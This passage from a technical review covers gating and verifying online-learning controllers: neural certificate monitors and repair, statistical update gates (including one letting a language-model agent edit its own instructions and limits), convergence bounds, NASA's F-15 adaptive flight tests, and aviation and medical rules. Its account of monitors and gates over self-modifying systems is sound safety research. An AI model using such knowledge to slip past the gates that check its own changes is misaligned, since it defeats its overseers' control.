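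Saccani and colleagues propose two schemes for updating a controller. The scheduled scheme attempts an update at fixed intervals, each time measuring the state and calculating the largest gain allowed. If that gain is positive, it optimises a new controller within the limit. Otherwise it keeps the old one. The triggered scheme fixes the gain limit in advance and waits until the state is small enough before updating. The stability proof doesn't require an optimal controller, so the optimisation can stop early when time is short.

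The experiments use the scheduled scheme. In one simulation, two robots pass through a narrow valley, and the gate checks a possible update every two steps. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35.1% lower than with a controller trained in advance and then fixed, and 40.3% lower when the robots were suddenly pushed. In the other simulation, a robot follows a circle while avoiding two moving obstacles, attempting an update at every step. Its cost was lower than with either the fixed controller or a planner that recalculates its next actions at every step.

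The guarantee requires a known upper bound on G and an accurate model from which the controller works out the disturbances. If disturbances never fade, the same method shows only that the state stays bounded.

### Checking and repairing neural certificates

Some systems use a neural network as a certificate. A barrier certificate for safety is a function that is at least 0 on all starting states, negative on all unsafe states, and never falls below 0 during a run. Checking these conditions on the whole state space is slow. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, report that an existing tool took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. The tool had not finished after two hours on a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons.

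Their monitor checks only the region that the system could reach in the near future. If it receives a new state every ε seconds and the emergency response takes h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε. The 2ε is needed because the result arrives up to ε seconds after the state it concerns and must remain valid for up to another ε, until the next result. If every check finishes on time and all earlier checks have passed, the monitor warns of a faulty certificate early enough for the emergency response.

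In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, a new state arrived every 0.1 seconds. The average check took under 16 milliseconds, even with a lookahead of 200 steps. But the theorem holds only if every check finishes in time, and the average doesn't establish that. Checks take longest near the boundary where B = 0, and the emergency response may also come too late there. The monitor found more faults with a longer lookahead. For the certificate on which the existing tool had failed, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 40 steps, and in 164 with 200 steps.

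The monitor uses only limits on the controller's outputs and has no access to the controller itself, so in principle it could check an online learner whose weights change, as long as the learner's outputs stay within those limits.

When a new obstacle invalidates a certificate, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, repair it only near the obstacle. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, the method tries up to three repairs:

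1. Keep the controller and adjust only the last layer of the certificate, which is a linear programme.
2. Adjust the controller as well.
3. Retrain both inside the box.

A run can cross between the two regions, so a valid certificate for each region is not enough to prove the whole system safe. Lv and colleagues therefore also compare the certificates' values just before and after every possible crossing, to ensure that no crossing takes a run from a safe value to an unsafe one.

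They added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four small control problems, and every repair succeeded. Where full retraining also succeeded, repair was 17.3 times as fast on average. Repairs took from about 11 seconds to 932 seconds. The longest was for the first obstacle in a pendulum problem, where full retraining had failed after two hours. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's.

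The size of the box affects repair. At 60% of the default size, repair failed on the pendulum problem and on one in which a car must climb a hill. At 140%, both required retraining inside the box. Each repair happens once, so the controller eventually stops changing if only finitely many obstacles ever appear, but otherwise repairs may go on forever.

### Gates with a fixed error budget

Often the only evidence for an update is a better score on test data, and these scores are noisy. A gate that tests each proposed update at the 5% level can accept a useless one by chance one time in 20. Over 40 independent useless updates, the chance of accepting at least one can reach 87%.

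*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole sequence of tests a single error budget. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, and Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. For a budget of 0.05, test number k may use the error level 0.05/(k(k + 1)). These levels (0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and so on) add up to 0.05, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement is at most 5%. This holds even if each proposed change depends on earlier results, provided that each test draws its sample after the change is final.

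When applied to an image classifier, the gate accepted the first candidate, which was right on 3,941 sampled images that the current version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the current version got right. It rejected the second candidate, for which the counts were 401 and 405.

The budget makes later tests much stricter. Wu and colleagues consider a candidate with a true average gain of 0.1, judged on at most 512 observations, each 1 or −1. They calculate that it has a 28.7% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level used for the tenth test.

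This strictness can stop the updates altogether, even when good proposals remain. Suppose a real improvement can make any given test result at most C times as likely as it would be without one. Test k then passes with probability at most C times its error level, so the expected number of accepted updates is at most 0.05C. Almost surely, only finitely many updates are accepted, and the parameters eventually become constant. But with 512 observations of 1 or −1 per test, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the bound has no practical value. If later tests use more and more data, the bound no longer applies.

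Some gates accept changes that are slightly worse, and these small losses can add up. If each update may lose one percentage point of accuracy, 20 updates may lose 20 points. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with studying this effect, called bio-creep, in medical software in 2021. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a gate that lets a language-model agent edit its own instructions and limits if a cautious estimate of the gain is no lower than minus a tolerance. If the tolerance is positive, small losses can add up here too. The gate allows for the edit's effect on future data and requires more evidence if performance is drifting.

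Sengupta does not prove that these parts together keep the agent within its error budget. The agent solved four or five more of the 52 coding tasks than a control version did, but those runs left out the gate for edits because it was too slow, so they are not evidence that the gate works.

Comparing every version with the same fixed reference prevents creep. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, do this for each prediction. They keep the original network and require the adapted one to give every class at least a fixed fraction of the probability the original gives it. If the fraction is 90%, a class with an original probability of 0.8 must keep at least 0.72. If the system cannot confirm that the adapted network meets this requirement, it uses the original network's prediction.

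### When updates must stop

A gate that tests only safety can let a learner's weights keep changing forever. In the one-weight network described earlier, every weight between 1.9 and 2.1 passes, so a learner could alternate between 1.95 and 2.05 indefinitely.

Requiring every update to improve a score does not guarantee that the parameters settle either. The score could fall from 1 to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, with each improvement half the size of the one before, while the parameters keep jumping between two distant regions.

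A minimum improvement solves the problem. Let V be a score that depends only on the parameters and is never negative, where lower is better. Suppose the gate accepts an update only if it lowers V by at least δ, for some fixed δ > 0. If V starts at V₀, then after n accepted updates

0 ≤ V ≤ V₀ − nδ

so n is at most V₀/δ. The parameters change only when the gate accepts an update, so they are constant after the last one. Thus ◇□(next θ = θ) holds on every trace, whatever data arrive. For example, if a classifier makes 120 errors on a fixed set of 1,000 images and each update must remove at least five, there can be at most 24 updates.

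Here V is a decreasing function like those in the earlier proofs, but the gate enforces the decrease. The argument requires no proof about the learning rule, so it works even for a network with billions of parameters. The verifier only has to check that the gate computes V correctly and that no change can bypass the gate.

The bound limits the number of updates but not their timing, so the 24th could come after many years. The bound also depends on V staying the same between updates. If new test data raise V by a total of R, the bound becomes (V₀ + R)/δ. R may have no limit for a recommender that measures V on last week's users. Similarly, the margin h in Hespanha and Morse's supervisor does not force switching to end, because new data keep changing the error scores.

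If the gate can only estimate V from samples, it can combine the minimum improvement with an error budget. Each test must then show that the improvement exceeds δ, not just 0. For a classifier with a 35% error rate and a δ of one percentage point, there are at most 35 updates with probability at least 95%.

A large δ gives a small bound but makes the gate reject many useful changes. A learner that improves in tiny steps has to combine many of them into one proposal. If the environment changes, a fixed V may block the updates needed to adapt. Engineers can choose a new V after each detected change. This allows at most V₀/δ further updates, where V₀ is now the starting value of the new score. The parameters then become constant if the engineers eventually stop replacing V.

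## Adaptive flight control and what certifiers accept

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight. The project aimed to help pilots control an aircraft whose behaviour had suddenly changed. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wing-sweep angle changed without the matching transfer of fuel. Its control system could not handle the change in stability.

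Computers moved all the F-15's control surfaces, with no mechanical backup, so engineers could simulate damage in software. They could lock one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help control roll. They could also make the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded to the angle of attack.

### A learner that only watched

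The first version flew in 2003. Its controller relied on aerodynamic derivatives, which measure how strongly the angle of attack or a control surface affects the forces and turning moments on the aircraft. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) explains that a network with fixed weights supplied baseline values. An estimation program calculated corrections from flight data, and a second network, which learned online, stored the corrections that passed a set of confidence tests. NASA recorded the second network's output but did not send it to the controller.

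The baseline network contained an error that provided a useful test: it had learned from data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft now had round ones. The team discovered this after flights in 1999 and deliberately left it uncorrected. In two automated manoeuvres, the program estimated nearly the same correction for the effect of angle of attack on pitching, 0.0025 and 0.0024, which changed the baseline value by more than 50%. Two other corrections were less consistent, with one varying from 0.0017 to 0.0030. When engineers added the corrections to a simulator, it matched the flight data more closely, and the predicted handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best of three levels.

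Recording an online learner's output without using it is a safe way to test the learner. But this cannot reveal problems caused by feedback, because the output has no effect on the data the learner receives.

### Proofs and monitors for the first network

The second network was a dynamic cell structure, which represents its data by a set of linked nodes. It adds nodes as needed and moves existing ones towards new data, much as the averaging learner moves θ towards a reading. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, used Lyapunov theory to prove that learning in this and other networks converges within a bounded time. The proofs assume stationary data. Damage breaks this assumption just when the aircraft most needs the learner, although the assumption may hold again once the data stop changing.

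Yerramalla and colleagues developed monitors for networks that learn from changing data. *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, describes four numbers based on distances between the network's nodes and the data they should represent. All four should approach zero as the network learns. In tests on simulator data at 20 frames per second, the numbers jumped when the left stabilator locked at frame 100, then returned to near zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. Recovery took longer after the simulated loss of half the right aileron.

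The paper calls these functions "Lyapunov-like", but a fall in their values after one failure does not prove that they will fall after the next. The functions also measure only how well the network represents its data, so they could be near zero while the aircraft is unstable.

A separate novelty detector checks for unusual incoming data. It transforms 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight and encloses them in the smallest possible sphere. New points outside the sphere count as novel, and the damaged aileron produced points further outside than the locked stabilator did. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, use the size and duration of the novelty to separate brief disturbances from real failures. They also add a confidence measure, the validity index, to each network output. They recommend the index for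 networks that learn from a buffer of stored data, because the stability monitors work well only when each new data point immediately changes the network.

### Reasoning without knowing the data

Monitors show what the learner has done so far. Mili and colleagues proposed a general framework for verifying online learners and gave preliminary results for multilayer perceptrons and radial basis function networks, two common kinds of neural network. Their work draws on refinement calculus, in which one specification refines another if every program that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

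Refinement suits learners because it can cover a whole set of possible future parameter values. For example, the averaging learner's estimate stays between 8 and 12 if it starts there and every reading lies in that range, so the verification doesn't depend on which readings in the range arrive or in what order.

### A network that adjusted the controls

In 2006 NASA let a different network influence the aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes how a reference model calculated the response the pilot should get from each stick movement. A fixed controller issued commands to produce that response, and the network added a correction to them. The correction was a weighted sum of inputs such as the tracking error and the angle of attack, so changing a weight had the same effect as changing one of the controller's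 gains.

The network updated its weights 80 times a second. For one weight w with input b, the learning rule was

w′ = −G(ub + L|u|w)

where u is an error signal, G sets the speed of learning, and L limits the growth of w. The second term is a form of leakage, but it disappears when the error is zero, so the weight does not decay during quiet flight. If b stays between −1 and 1 and L = 0.5, for example, w cannot grow beyond 2 in either direction if it starts within that range. At w = 2, the second term is at least as large as the first.

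The engineers also added dead zones and fixed weight limits, so they used all three standard repairs for parameter drift. They set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen when a healthy aircraft flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues write in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounded tracking error and weights. Boundedness does not imply that the weights converge or that the aircraft is pleasant to fly.

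The network ran on a single computer without a backup, so another safety monitor, the floating limiter, checked its commands. The limiter let commands change quickly within a small window, and the window could move slowly. This allowed the network to make large, gradual adjustments to rebalance a damaged aircraft. If a sudden large command reached the edge of the window, the limiter slowed the command, and it switched the research system off if the command stayed at the edge. It also switched the system off at once if a command crossed fixed outer limits. The limiter caused no unnecessary shutdowns in normal flying, but it switched the system off a few times during aggressive flying.

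### Better stability without convergence

The network helped most when engineers used the canards to make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth measured the phase margin, the extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A more negative canard setting means a more severe simulated failure.

| Canard setting | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
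| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

At −1.5, without learning, an 18% drop in the loop's gain would have made the aircraft unstable. With learning, the loop could tolerate a drop of about 44%.

But the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated, at the same canard setting, a test in which the stick moves back and forth at increasing frequency. One weight reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely after the second test, but the higher gain reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have excited vibrations in the structure. The learning rule could not balance this risk against better tracking because it had no measurement of the stability margin, and Bosworth suggests adding such a measurement.

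These phase margins describe a controller with fixed weights. Bosworth calculated the margins with learning by freezing the weights at their average over the test, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. Comparisons with weights from other moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable, but did not prove that the system was stable while the weights were changing.

### A weight that settled at the wrong value

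Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report mixed results in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* from tests with the left stabilator locked. Two pilots flew in close formation and rated the aircraft from 1 (best) to 10. With the stabilator locked 2 degrees from its normal position, turning the network on improved one pilot's rating for precise tracking from 3 to 2. The other pilot's rating worsened from 3 to 4 for pitch and 7 for roll. This pilot experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and keep the motion going.

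The largest cause of the oscillation was a pitch weight that responded to rolling. When the engineers set it to zero in a model of the aircraft, the roll response became more normal, but rolling inputs disturbed the pitch more. Changing a roll weight from −0.15 to −0.5 also restored the roll response, with no apparent drawback. The network had not made this change because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, where they were too small to trigger learning.

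The roll weight had therefore stabilised, but at a value that made the aircraft hard to fly.

The pilots were also learning, which makes it hard to tell how much the network contributed. One pilot first rated precise tracking with a locked stabilator as 5 without the network, but gave the same failure a 3 on a later flight. He, Lee and Davies also warn that a pilot and a learning controller may adapt to each other in harmful ways.

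### Redesigning the learning rule

Burken and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the network's inputs. One was the fixed controller's output, which depends on the same tracking error as the learning signal. If b is roughly proportional to u, the product ub is roughly proportional to u² and rarely changes sign, so the weight tends to grow in one direction, like the gain k in the rule k′ = x². Communication with the flight computer also took four to five updates, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. This delay caused errors that learning could not remove, so the weight kept growing until the aircraft oscillated, which added more error.

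The team replaced this input and used one dead zone per axis instead of one for each weight. They also slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres, made the weights decay slightly at every update, and changed how the network corrected yaw. In the same rolling manoeuvre with a locked stabilator, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without learning, about the same or worse with the first design, and 7 with the new one.

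| Controller | Average rating for precise tracking with a locked stabilator |
|---|---|
| No learning | 4 |
| First learning rule | 5 |
| Revised learning rule | 3 |

The averages come from few ratings. The team also designed the revision after studying locked-stabilator flights, so its success in similar flights is weak evidence that it would handle unanticipated failures. Bomben and colleagues had already noted that the first design needed a lot of tuning, which contradicts the promise of coping with unforeseen failures.

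### Aviation rules

*Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, states that adaptive controllers must be proven highly safe and reliable before they can be used in safety-critical aircraft. In 2016 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a research report on how such systems might satisfy existing certification standards. The report did not authorise any system to learn in service.

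The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires developers to trace code to requirements and test it against them. An online learner's code can stay the same while its parameters change, so its learning rule can go through this process. It is harder to write requirements that cover every parameter value the rule might produce.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers models that finish training before approval and excludes online learning. Applicants must define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and verify both the trained model and the version installed in the aircraft. The joint standard that SAE and EUROCAE have been developing, ARP6983/ED-324, also focuses on models trained offline whose parameters stay fixed in operation.

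### Medical devices

The FDA provides a way to change a medical device's model after authorisation. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, including whether they happen automatically and whether all devices receive the same change
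- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with criteria that each update must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

The protocol works like an update gate whose acceptance criteria are fixed before anyone knows the new parameters. It does not require a proof that the parameters will settle. A device can also learn as part of its ordinary authorised operation, as the Omnipod pumps do when they recalculate a user's baseline insulin rate.

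| Document | May parameters change in service? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FAA research report, 2016 | It grants no permission | Existing software and safety standards still apply |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Outside its scope | Representative data and verification of the fixed model |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard | Outside its scope | A documented development process and verification of the fixed model |
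| FDA guidance, 2024 | Yes, within an authorised plan | Planned changes, a test protocol and a risk assessment |

A medical manufacturer can often test an update before patients receive it. The F-15's network changed its weights 80 times a second, and there is no time to test each change while a damaged aircraft is in flight. An aviation version of the FDA's plan would therefore have to authorise the learning rule and its limits rather than each update.

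### Should an aircraft's parameters be frozen?

Freezing the parameters means the controller in service is the same one that was tested. It also removes failures caused by learning, such as the growing weights. The F-15 flights support this choice for moderate damage. The fixed controller and the pilots coped well with a locked stabilator, and the first learning rule sometimes made matters worse.

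The benefit of learning appears with more severe changes. At a canard setting of −1.5, learning more than doubled the phase margin. Engineers could design a fixed controller for that failure, but they would have to anticipate it and provide a way to recognise it in flight.

Whether learning is worth the risk depends on how often it is active. Suppose severe damage occurs once in 10 million flight hours and a learner would save half of the damaged aircraft. The learner then prevents one accident per 20 million hours. If it is always active, it must cause fewer than one accident per 20 million hours in healthy aircraft to be worth the risk. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 60 million hours without an accident caused by learning.

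Suppose the learner starts only when a detector reports damage, and the detector raises one false alarm per 100,000 hours. The learner's harm would equal its benefit if it caused an accident in one of every 200 false alarms. About 600 representative false alarms without an accident would rule out a higher rate with the same confidence. The detector must still recognise real damage quickly, and engineers must show separately that the learner helps after damage.

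Another option is to let the parameters adapt after damage and freeze them once the aircraft responds well. On the F-15, this could have kept most of the improvement in stability while preventing the later rise in gain. But losing fuel or slowing down to land can change the aircraft's behaviour again, so the controller would need a rule for restarting adaptation. A damaged aircraft only has to stay controllable until it lands, so its specification could require recovery within a few seconds and bounded weights for the rest of the flight, even if the weights never settle.
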